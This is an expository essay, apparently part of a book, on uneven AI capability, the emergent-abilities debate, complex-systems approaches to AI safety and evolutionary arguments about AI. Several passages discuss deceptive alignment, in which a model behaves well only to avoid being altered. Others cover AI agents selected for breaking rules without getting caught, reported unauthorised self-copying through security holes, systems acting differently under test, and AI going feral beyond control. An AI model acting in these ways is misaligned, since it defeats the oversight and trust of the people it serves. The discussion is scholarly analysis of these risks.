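Mitchell set out her current view in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026. According to her newsletter note *On AI and "Jagged Intelligence"*, she had proposed the calmer title "The Nature of AI's Intelligence", but the journal chose the published title and the subtitle about "dangerous unknowns". "Jagged" describes a system that is excellent at some problems but fails at others that people would consider similar. A person who can do advanced mathematics can also do a child's homework, but Mitchell argues that we cannot assume the same of an LLM.

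Her best example is a word problem from researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size is irrelevant, so the answer is

44 + 58 + 88 = 190

Some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Every model the Apple researchers tested did worse on problems with irrelevant details like this than on the originals.

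Mitchell criticizes benchmarks because of examples like this. A model may have seen the questions in training. GPT-4, for instance, did much better on programming problems published before its training data ended than on later ones. A model may also be right for the wrong reason. A 2018 neural network was more likely to call a skin lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph. Accuracy on one version of a question is also weak evidence of accuracy on another.

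All three examples were old by the time she published them. The kiwi results come from 2024 models, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. Memorisation also cannot explain how AI systems solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved before. Her general claim that strange failures "have not gone away" needs evidence from current models, and five months later a group at Google supplied some.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with four slightly different versions of the same task. ConceptARC had grouped its puzzles for a similar reason, but the paper does not cite it, so this is only a resemblance. Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models each question six times. They measured ordinary accuracy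 and also estimated the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try but averaged only 86% on the stricter measure. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% and 92.4%. If its errors had been random, it would have given 16 correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶ ≈ 0.70). It did better because it mostly failed the same few questions every time and was almost perfectly consistent on the rest. Weaker models repeatedly failed some questions and were also inconsistent on others, and the worst of the 18 scored 19% on the stricter measure.

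Most errors are now visual rather than textual. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, mistakes such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction made up 73% of all wrong answers. They did not rerun the kiwi test, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on their arithmetic and symbol-handling families, even on the stricter measure. Longer reasoning did little to reduce the visual errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at high effort instead of low, its strict score rose from 55% to 98% on the mathematical and symbolic families, but only from 67% to 70% on the visual ones.

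One of the older faults persists. In 8% of wrong answers, a model either gave the solution to a familiar version of a puzzle, ignoring the detail that had changed, or accepted a false premise. Lewis and Mitchell tested for a similar fault with their shuffled alphabets.

The exam provides less evidence about people than its name suggests. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during writing, so the error rates do not apply to everyday use. People working without tools correctly answered 91% of the original questions in the final set, slightly below the accuracy of the twelve best models on a single try. Nobody asked them the same question repeatedly or gave them the variants, so the exam does not show that people are more consistent than models.

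It does show that people and models find different things hard. Across the original pool of questions, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the tasks people did best and the models did worst. Mitchell's description of the pattern therefore holds up better than her examples. The gaps are closing quickly. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, scored 50% on the strict measure, and its successor scored 74% in November.

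### Fractured representations

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed that ordinary training can produce a network that gives the right outputs but is badly organised inside, which could explain why a capable network might fail on a slight variation. They called this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured if the network stores one idea in several unconnected pieces, and entangled if things that should be separate affect each other.

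Their evidence came from Picbreeder, the website on which Stanley's alien face had turned into a car. Each Picbreeder image comes from a small network that takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour. For a skull and other pictures, the researchers used the standard training method to teach a second network of the same structure to draw the same picture. The two outputs were almost identical. The researchers then varied one connection at a time. In the original, evolved network, one connection opened and closed the skull's mouth and another made an eye wink. In the trained network, similar changes mostly warped the picture in meaningless ways. The evolved network also computed both halves of the symmetrical face together, while the trained one had in effect learned each half separately.

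Kumar and colleagues suggest that large models may have the same defect, which could make them worse at generalising, learning new things and being creative. It would also explain how a model can apply an idea in one context and miss it in another. They link the difference to how each network was made. Picbreeder's users had no final picture in mind and kept images that seemed to lead somewhere interesting, which favoured networks that could vary in sensible ways.

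The experiment clearly shows that networks can behave identically but work very differently inside. It is weak evidence about LLMs, because the trained network saw a single picture, and learning that mouths open would not have helped it. That learning does help a model trained on millions of faces, since treating the mouth as one movable thing makes all of them easier to predict. Kumar and colleagues present the extension to large models as a hypothesis.

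Some of the results in *Humanity's First Exam* fit the hypothesis. Among the twelve best models, failing one question in a family only weakly predicted failing its near-copies, as expected if a model stored a skill in separate pieces. But Kelly and colleagues also found that models from different companies tended to fail the same question. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and rarely missed the other three. If each network had fractured in its own way, the failures should be more scattered, so the cause in such cases is probably a feature of the question or of training data the models share.

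## From 2022: Do new abilities emerge as models grow?

Kumar and colleagues had to look inside their networks because two networks with the same output can work very differently. The dispute over "emergent abilities" in large language models began instead with test scores, which stay near zero in small models and then climb steeply in larger ones. Machine learning researchers took the word "emergent" from physics, and three complexity researchers later complained that it had lost most of its meaning in the transfer.

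### Anderson's argument

The physicist Philip Anderson published "More Is Different" in *Science* in 1972. Many particle physicists then regarded their own subject as fundamental and the other sciences as applications of it. Anderson agreed that everything obeys the same basic laws, but denied that anyone could start from those laws and work out the rest. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) quotes his claim that "entirely new properties appear" at each level of complexity.

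Anderson's main example was broken symmetry. The laws that govern an ammonia molecule favour neither of its two forms, and the molecule flips between them tens of billions of times a second. A sugar molecule also has two forms, left-handed and right-handed, but it is too big to flip and stays in the form it started in. Vicsek's flock also breaks a symmetry when it settles on a direction that its rule did not favour. Physicists then need a new variable, such as the flock's degree of alignment, which is useless for describing a single particle. Anderson later took part in the Santa Fe Institute's founding workshops.

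### Steinhardt and the uranium pile

In January 2022, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, applied the argument to AI in *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*. He used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from a quantitative increase, and "phase transition" for the sharp ones. One of his examples was GPT-3, which could learn a task from a few examples in its instructions, though nobody had trained it to do that. In another, a small network memorised its training examples within 1,000 steps but got almost nothing else right. It began to solve new examples after about 100,000 steps and was nearly perfect on them by a million.

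Most machine learning researchers forecast by extending trends. Steinhardt had a good deal of sympathy with this approach, but thought it predicted its own failure, because one of the trends was that trends were breaking more often. He dated four breaks to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and admitted that recent examples probably came to mind more easily. Four hand-picked dates are weak evidence that breaks were becoming more frequent. Even if they weren't, a dangerous ability that arrived without warning would be a safety problem, because nobody would have tested safeguards against it.

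He gave an example in *ML systems will have weird failure modes*. A system that could plan far ahead and understood its own training might do what its trainers wanted only to avoid being altered, then pursue a different goal after release. Alignment researchers call this deceptive alignment. Steinhardt thought the story unlikely as written, partly because training could just as well produce a system that shares its trainers' goals. But he no longer dismissed it just because current systems were bad at planning, since their planning could improve as they grew.

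Steinhardt compared AI to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi built in Chicago by piling up uranium. According to Steinhardt, a pile 56 layers high would do nothing, while one of 57 layers, left alone, would kill everyone nearby. Strictly, the lower pile does do something. If each neutron produces k new ones on average, a single neutron starts a chain with a total of

1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

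neutrons, provided k is below 1. That is 10 neutrons when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Fermi's team measured this growth as the pile rose and worked out in advance which layer would make the reaction self-sustaining. The threshold was sharp, but a smooth quantity predicted it. Steinhardt's point was that AI researchers had no such quantity to measure, and no equivalent of the cadmium rods that kept the pile under control.

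In a 2023 essay, *Emergent deception and emergent optimization*, he instead offered two rules of thumb for what to expect, though not when to expect it. An ability that would help a model predict its training data better will probably appear eventually, and as models grow, complicated strategies tend to replace simple ones.

### A jump in arithmetic

A paper from Google and several collaborators made the idea famous. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They adapted their general definition of emergence from Steinhardt and Anderson and cited Stephanie Forrest's work on emergent computation, so at least the word has a documented source in complexity science.

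One of their curves shows scores on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3's score stayed close to zero as training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations, in a version with 13 billion parameters. The score of another model, LaMDA, rose sharply only at 68 billion parameters. Krakauer and colleagues give figures for three-digit addition alone: 1% with six billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion.

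A second case shows why a flat curve may not mean a permanent limit. Given a single worked example, GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause, and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. Google then trained PaLM, a much larger model, without that change. A version with 62 billion parameters still failed, but the full model, with 540 billion, succeeded.

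Wei and colleagues considered factors besides size. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where larger models had not, perhaps because its training data was better. They also warned that a test that gives no credit for partly correct answers could hide gradual progress.

### The metric critique

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned that warning into a theory. Suppose an answer consists of L tokens, the words or fragments that a model produces one at a time, and the model gets each one right with probability p. If the errors are independent, then

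probability that the whole answer is right = pᴸ

For an answer of five tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.77 |

The second column falls steadily as the model improves. The third looks like an ability appearing suddenly, especially on a graph of only a few models.

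Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.3 gets 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, of five-token answers right. On a test of 100 such questions, it has a 78% chance of scoring zero and so appearing to have no ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Scoring whole answers produced the familiar jump, but counting wrong tokens in the same answers showed smooth improvement. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods. One required an exact match, and the other was multiple choice, where a model's score on a question can go from 0 to 1 when its confidence in the right option rises from 49% to 51%. They also produced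 apparent emergence in image-recognition networks by giving credit only when a network classified a whole set of images correctly.

Stanford HAI's *AI’s ostensible emergent abilities are mirage* suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. That went further than the evidence, because the underlying paper says that language models may have emergent abilities and that only some of the earlier claims look like mirages. Many of the tasks that matter for safety are also all-or-nothing. A program written to break into a bank does no damage if one essential line is wrong. If an attack needs 50 steps in a row, a system that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in about 8% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in about 61%. A small, smooth improvement on each step can therefore produce a large increase in successful attacks.

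### What is still hard to predict

Later studies found jumps that remained when the metric changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compared models by their pre-training loss, the average error in predicting text, instead of their size. On two large multiple-choice exams, scores stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level and then improved. The same turning point appeared when the researchers used a continuous measure, the probability that the model gave to the right answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, jumped together.

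*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that networks of the same size, trained from different random starting points, fell into two groups, one that had learned a task well and one that had not. The split remained under a continuous measure of error. If, for example, 10% of small networks learn to add, 50% of medium ones and 90% of large ones, the average rises smoothly with size, even though each network either can add or can't. This makes forecasting harder, because a company usually trains its largest model only once and so sees one result, not the average.

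The critics and their opponents are both partly right. Some jumps came from the scoring, and a forecaster who uses finer measurements and more questions will be surprised less often. For five-digit answers, a forecaster can even use the formula to estimate when the jump will come. But nobody knows how many steps it takes to prove a given theorem or deceive a given person, or how the accuracy of each step depends on the loss. A threshold in the loss is a useful warning for the next model only after an earlier model has crossed it. Forecasts from all these curves also depend on developers keeping the method fixed. The rise in ARC scores since 2024 came largely from new methods, which nobody could have forecast from a curve of size against performance.

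### Five conditions for emergence

Complexity researchers had a different objection. To David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, it hardly mattered whether the curves jumped, because their definition of emergence does not require suddenness. Nor does suddenness prove emergence: a program can start working abruptly when a programmer adds the last missing loop, and nobody calls that emergence. The three researchers wanted to reserve the word for cases where a network performs well because it has formed new coarse-grained variables inside, which is close to the account of mechanism that Yudkowsky had demanded. They listed five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

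| Condition | What it means | Their view of the evidence from LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding more parts produces a new organisation that has a simpler description | Higher scores do not show that the network has reorganised |
| Criticality | A rapid change, as in a phase transition, brings a new organisation | "Scale" combines text and parameters, and is not one dial like temperature |
| Compression | The system makes use of a compressed internal model | OthelloGPT is a possible case |
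| Novel bases | The system finds a small "alphabet" of building blocks for its data | A few suggestive studies |
| Generalisation | Abilities from one task solve different tasks | Some evidence, but several claimed abilities proved fragile |

They also distinguished two kinds of system. In "knowledge-out" systems, such as crystals, complicated behaviour comes from many simple parts following simple rules. Quartz, for example, produces a voltage when squeezed because of how its atoms are arranged. In "knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and LLMs, much of the complexity comes from outside. Training adjusts an LLM's parameters to fit an enormous quantity of human writing. If that writing already contains most of what people know about the world, a model could become very capable by copying it in detail, without forming a simpler description of the world.

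This is a sensible reason to ask for more evidence about LLMs, but the boundary is less firm than it looks. The paper classes flocking as knowledge-in emergence because evolution shaped each bird's habits. Flocking counts even though natural selection may have favoured those habits precisely because flocks survive better. So training on rich data cannot by itself disqualify an ability, and the demand for an internal mechanism is what separates the cases.

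Berti and colleagues adopted that demand and made it easier to apply. They ask whether some compact mechanism inside the network tracks the ability, whether changing the mechanism changes the behaviour, and whether a person who knows the mechanism can ignore the individual weights. In their view, a sudden rise in a curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Most of the 137 abilities Wei catalogued have not been tested against this standard.

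### The board inside OthelloGPT

The best-known candidate is OthelloGPT, a small network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs, and each move flips a line of the opponent's discs, so whether a move is legal depends on the colours of discs all over the board. OthelloGPT was trained only on lists of moves, written as names of squares. The researchers then trained simple classifiers on its internal activity and found that they could recover the state of each of the 64 squares.

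Krakauer and colleagues regard this as a possible case of emergence through compression, since a board summarises a long list of moves. It happened without any increase in size, which supports their view that emergence and jumps are separate. But they caution that a later study suggested the internal board was really a large "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules that each cover a few situations. They also think there is only weak evidence that the network used its board to choose moves.

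The second reservation seems too severe. In the original experiments, the researchers altered the network's activity so that the classifier read a different board, and the predicted moves mostly changed to ones legal on the altered board. Berti and colleagues ask for this kind of intervention. The first reservation is harder to answer, because a bag of rules can respond correctly to such a change without being much simpler than the list of moves. A network that plays one game is also very different from an LLM.

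### Capability and intelligence

Proof of emergent capability would not have convinced Krakauer and colleagues that LLMs are intelligent. They allow that LLMs might have such capability, which they link to Anderson's "more is different", but they link emergent intelligence to the opposite motto, "less is more". In their account, an intelligent system solves many problems with a few ideas, uses little energy, and can adapt an idea from one field to another. Their example is the inverse square law, which physicists use for gravity, electric charge, light and sound.

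A calculator contains many clever methods but cannot connect them or turn one into another. They wrote that a gifted mathematician "is clearly not just a vast assemblage of diverse calculators" and is usually rather poor at calculating. They saw little reason to expect intelligence from LLMs, because developers had trained the models to hit one benchmark after another. They also cited researchers at Anthropic, who had found massive complexity behind a model's responses even in simple contexts.

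Their other evidence came from an experiment in which monkeys and people learned two sets of pairings between arbitrary symbols. Through trial and error, both species developed the same arrangement of activity in the hippocampus, which let them infer which set was in force. People could also develop it within minutes if someone explained the task. Krakauer and colleagues noted that nobody had shown that an explanation could reorganise an LLM in this way. LLMs can follow new rules that a user explains, but what changes inside them when they do is an open question.

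### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics was an unlucky example, because in 2026 AI systems started solving open problems in large numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic worked with the company's internal models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

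The calculator comparison would fit better if machines had searched huge numbers of cases for a counterexample, since one is enough to disprove a general claim, but djbinder found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report only 78 counterexamples, or 21%, among the 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October. Most of the rest prove or disprove a universal statement by general argument. Even the 78 need not have come from brute-force search, since constructing a counterexample can take insight.

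The share of counterexamples does not directly measure analogy, which was central to the contrast. The most telling evidence on analogy comes from the mathematician Roman Sauer, who recognised his own idea in OpenAI's solutions. His favourite trick replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems mix over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he reports that the trick appeared in solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Krakauer and colleagues had quoted Henri Poincaré's remark that mathematics is the art of giving the same name to different things, and using one trick on two distant problems is an example of that art. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, also describes clever new ideas in the papers, and expects mathematicians who understand them to find further uses for them.

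The October results also did not depend on an assemblage of machines. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says that one agent with one prompt produced almost all of them. At least in mathematics, these systems can do what Krakauer and colleagues thought distinguished a mathematician from a pile of calculators. The results refute that comparison, but not their paper's prediction that LLMs would exceed people in many capabilities.

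### How much for how little

The results do not refute the efficiency criterion, because a count of solved problems leaves out what the solutions cost. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result took three hours of computing worth $100 to $1,000. But OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems to get 372 results. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, each result cost about $1,000 to $11,000. That is still much less than the salary of a mathematician who spends a year on one problem.

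The comparison changes if it includes training. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so 40 years of living and learning use about 7,000 kilowatt-hours. Training a leading model takes at least thousands of times as much energy, and more text than any mathematician could read. But a company trains a model once and can then use it on every problem in the subject, while each mathematician has to learn the subject separately. Whether the model counts as efficient therefore depends on how many problems it is used for, and Krakauer and colleagues do not say how to divide the energy and text used in training among them.

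They also wanted solutions that people can pass on in a few words. The October results came as papers that mathematicians can read, but Aaronson still wrote of "if and when" they would understand them. Only ten came with the prompt and a summary of the model's attempts, according to Leech and colleagues, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model usually went straight to a good idea or tried a thousand bad ones. Its internal workings are even more obscure. A model could find an elegant proof in an extremely wasteful way.

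The distinction matters less for safety than for a theory of mind, because an inefficient system can still find a flaw in a power grid. But efficiency affects who can afford such a system and how many copies they can run, and it may be improving fast. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September took 88 hours (Awan, 2026, *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*) and used about 10,000 agents. If all of them ran throughout, that is a century of machine time for one problem, compared with an average of about three hours for each result a month later. The problems differ in difficulty, so the ratio doesn't measure progress, but several of the October results were also major.

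## From 2022: AI safety researchers take up complex-systems ideas

While complexity researchers argued about whether language models show real emergence, some AI safety researchers used ideas from complexity science to study the companies that build the models, the markets that determine which ones succeed, and the societies that come to depend on them. Earlier alignment writers such as Yudkowsky and Omohundro had mostly reasoned about a single machine and its goal.

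### Accidents without a single cause

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, took up the complex-systems view as a doctoral student in Jacob Steinhardt's lab. In 2022 he and Thomas Woodside explained it in a series of posts called *Pragmatic AI Safety*. They wanted researchers to treat safety as a property of a sociotechnical system, which includes people and organisations as well as machines.

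Hendrycks and Woodside thought safety researchers put too much trust in short causal stories, in which someone invents a technique, a company adds it to a model, and the model becomes safe. Engineers used to analyse accidents similarly, by tracing a chain of events back to a root cause. Many industries have given up this method because the parts of a complex system affect each other. For example, if a safeguard works well, managers may see so few accidents that they decide they can do without it. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore looked for diffuse causes, such as deadlines, funding, and whether staff feel able to report a fault. The engineer Nancy Leveson, who has advised several hazardous industries, considers safety culture the most important diffuse cause to fix. AI research had a poor safety culture in 2022, when many researchers rolled their eyes at any mention of alignment.

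Hendrycks and Woodside expected many of these factors to multiply. Suppose a safety technique has a 90% chance of working, but the company building the most advanced system has only a 10% chance of using it. The chance of success is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. Perfecting the technique would increase that to 10%, while increasing the chance of its use to 50% would bring it to 45%. They concluded that the field should spread its effort, like an investor with a portfolio. One reader objected that investors diversify by giving up some expected return to reduce risk, whereas safety researchers want the best chance of avoiding catastrophe. This is a fair criticism of the comparison, but it doesn't affect the argument that the factors multiply.

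Hendrycks and Woodside also recommended defence in depth, which uses safeguards that back each other up. If two independent safeguards each fail 10% of the time and either one is enough, both fail together only 1% of the time, because the failure rates multiply. Anyone using their advice has to work out which measures must all work and which are backups.

One of their sources was the sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after studying the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that in some systems serious accidents are inevitable, or "normal", even when everyone is competent. These systems are interactively complex, so that faults combine in ways the operators did not foresee, and tightly coupled, so that trouble spreads before anyone can step in. Extra safety devices can make things worse, because they add more parts that can interact.

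The power cut that stranded Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco in December 2025 fits this account fairly well. Asking remote staff to confirm what to do at a dark traffic light is a safeguard, and it works when cars need help at different times. The power cut made many cars ask at once. In the simplest model of a queue, with requests arriving at random, the average delay is

1 / (c − r)

where c is the number of requests the staff can answer per minute and r is the number that arrive. If the staff can answer 10 a minute, the delay is half a minute when 8 arrive and two minutes when 9.5 arrive. When 12 arrive, the backlog grows by two every minute for as long as the surge lasts. No car has to malfunction for the traffic to stop.

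The coupling was looser than in a nuclear plant, however, because a stationary car is usually fairly safe, while a reactor core still needs cooling after it shuts down. Waymo could also fix this particular weakness with more staff or fewer requests. Perrow would expect the next accident to come from some other combination of faults, a prediction that is hard to refute. The political scientist Todd La Porte, another of Hendrycks and Woodside's sources, was more hopeful. He studied organisations, such as aircraft carrier crews, that run dangerous systems with remarkably few accidents.

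Hendrycks and Woodside took their general lessons about complex systems mostly from *The Systems Bible*, a half-humorous book by the paediatrician John Gall. *Complex Systems*, a chapter of Hendrycks's safety textbook (2024), also lists a popular book by Murray Gell-Mann and an introduction by John Miller and Scott Page, who have both taught at the Santa Fe Institute. This listing documents Santa Fe's influence on AI safety, although the influence came through introductory books.

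### Does natural selection favour AI?

Hendrycks (2023) next argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition between companies and between armed forces will produce AI systems that deceive people and gain power, even if nobody sets out to build such systems. He started from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others.

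Hendrycks thought AI would easily meet all three. Companies and armies will want different agents for different jobs. Developers reuse code, data and designs, and imitate their rivals' successes, so new systems resemble old ones even without reproducing. Systems that are useful, or only seem useful, will spread faster. He compared an agent told not to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes make more money, and other companies will copy it.

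For a general account of selection he turned to an equation by George Price, which makes no reference to genes. It gives the change in the average value of a trait z over one generation:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here w is the number of copies an individual leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The first term is large when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term covers any difference between the copies and their originals.

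Suppose one agent in ten is lax about the law and lax agents leave 20% more copies than strict ones. If z is 1 for lax agents and 0 for strict ones, the first term is 0.018 / 1.02, so the lax share rises from 10% to 11.8% in one generation. After twelve generations it is about half. But if developers find and correct 15% of the lax agents' copies, the second term cancels the first and the share stays at 10%. If they correct more than a sixth, the lax agents die out. In general, if lax agents leave s times as many copies as strict ones, developers have to correct more than 1 − 1/s of those copies to eliminate them. So even when Lewontin's conditions are met, the outcome depends on how much an AI system gains by misbehaving and how often people notice and correct it.

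Hendrycks's broad definition of "selfish" also makes his conclusion easier to reach. It covers any behaviour that spreads an AI's information at the expense of others, with or without intent, and he says an AI that takes someone's job often fits the definition. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) also applies the term to AI systems that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable ones. Selection probably favours some behaviour of this kind, but the danger to humanity comes mainly from deception and the pursuit of power, and showing that selection favours those takes a separate argument.

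Hendrycks's argument resembles Farmer and Belin's 1990 warning, but he bases it on the work of Lewontin, Price and Richard Dawkins, so it comes mainly from evolutionary biology.

In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied that dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions too. They used Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. The more that intelligent planners direct it, the less it resembles blind selection. They argued that companies, customers and regulators want helpful, obedient AI, so they can breed it for docility, as farmers did with cattle. Boudry and Friederich agreed with Hendrycks that AI could be a grave danger if it "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

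In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry takes this possibility more seriously than the usual argument from instrumental convergence. He argues that natural selection has produced aggressive creatures, whereas instrumental convergence depends on disputed assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

### Evolvable AI

In 2026 *Evolvable AI*, by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, argued that AI was getting closer to going feral. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels has worked in both AI and artificial life, and Szathmáry co-wrote *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. The paper distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. Its debt to artificial life is documented, since its examples of ecosystem scenarios include Thomas Ray's Tierra.

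They did not find the comparison with farm animals reassuring. Breeding cows for milk does not make them better at escaping, but AI developers breed for intelligence, the trait that lets people control cows. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that decades of breeding better chess computers have not made them harder to control. The example is not very convincing, because a chess program only chooses moves on a board, while an agent that manages money and computer accounts has far more opportunity to get out of control.

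Boudry's argument about who does the selecting is stronger. Müller and colleagues had pointed out that anyone can copy and modify openly available models, and that criminals will select for skill at attacking. Boudry replies that dog breeders with different tastes are still breeders, and that they produced many kinds of dog. He attributes the criminals' systems to bad people rather than blind evolution, which clarifies who is to blame, but the systems would be just as harmful.

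The two sides also disagree about what would happen after an escape. Müller and colleagues liken attempts to wipe out feral AI to antibiotic treatment, which leaves the most resistant bacteria to multiply. Boudry accepts this, but expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. He also expects docile AI systems to help hunt the feral ones.

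In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding can go wrong even under human control, because breeders can judge a complex system only by its behavior, and tests may miss rare disasters. Statistics supports their point about tests. If a system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a system that people use a billion times a day would fail 300,000 times a day. This calculation assumes that the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, but Charles Ofria's organisms behaved differently during tests.

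The three researchers want people to keep complete, centralised control over the reproduction of AI systems, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. It is hard to see how this could apply to models that anyone can already download. Rana and Singh (2026) add in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators would first need a way to measure when a system is evolvable enough to require such controls.

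### Can a language model evolve?

In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), the artificial life researcher Arend Hintze tested this directly. He began with a short text that serves as a genome. When a computer runs the text as a program, it trains a tiny new language model on the text itself. The new model then generates the genome from memory, and any mistakes are mutations. Hintze gave each of 100 such models the same amount of computation, so those that needed less of it to train and copied themselves accurately left more working offspring. In 16 generations, the share of exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%. Two mutations accounted for most of the improvement. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two settings and happened to make the models learn the genome better.

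In an earlier run, Hintze had chosen parents by how few resources they used to replicate, and a mutant that barely trained took 99 of the 100 places in the population. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out.

Larger models were much harder to breed. Hintze had Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest practical language models, teach an untrained copy of its own network. After about three days on a consumer graphics card, the child beat guessing on standard tests by only about a third as much as its parent did. A model's weights are easy to copy exactly, but selection requires variation, which exact copies lack. When Hintze let tiny models mutate their weights as they copied them, some populations died out and others improved a little and then stalled. Twelve populations evolved a way to switch mutation off.

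Hintze concludes that large models are not on this path for now, but that someone could breed a tiny replicator to exploit a security flaw. A large model might still copy its weights and train the copy further, passing on what it had learned. Hintze calls this Lamarckian, as Farmer and Belin did in 1990. The paper cites Langton, Ray and Holland, so it belongs to the artificial life tradition.

These results weaken part of the case for urgency. Müller and colleagues had cited reports of AI systems copying themselves without permission, in some cases by exploiting security holes. They acknowledged that this was not yet evolution, and copying the weights exactly would not start it. But an AI agent also has instructions, which can vary while the weights stay the same.

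### A market that selects for bad arithmetic

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) bred instructions this way. Their 20 agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their instructions. The researchers gave them the same difficult arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. When one went bankrupt, a language model created its replacement by rewriting the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors. Nobody told the agents about the money or whether their answers were right.

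In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In another, wrong answers were free but each token of output cost one unit, so an agent lost money if it used more than 100 tokens. In a comparison group without money, the researchers replaced two agents at random each round. They ran each version ten times.

| Rule | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer |
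|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge for each token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Penalizing token use badly hurt the model's arithmetic, because the model has to write out its working to get such problems right. The surviving instructions included "You are a silent calculator". Accuracy tended to rise when replacement was random, so rewriting the instructions did not itself cause the decline.

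Pilgrim and colleagues chose a trade-off they already knew about. Most customers would stop paying for answers that were wrong nine times out of ten, so the result matters more where customers can't check the answers. It also shows a limit of the domestication argument. People set the rules of this market, so in Boudry's terms its agents were domesticated, yet they evolved a trait that nobody wanted. Similarly, breeders chose bulldogs for flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe.

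### Risks from groups of agents

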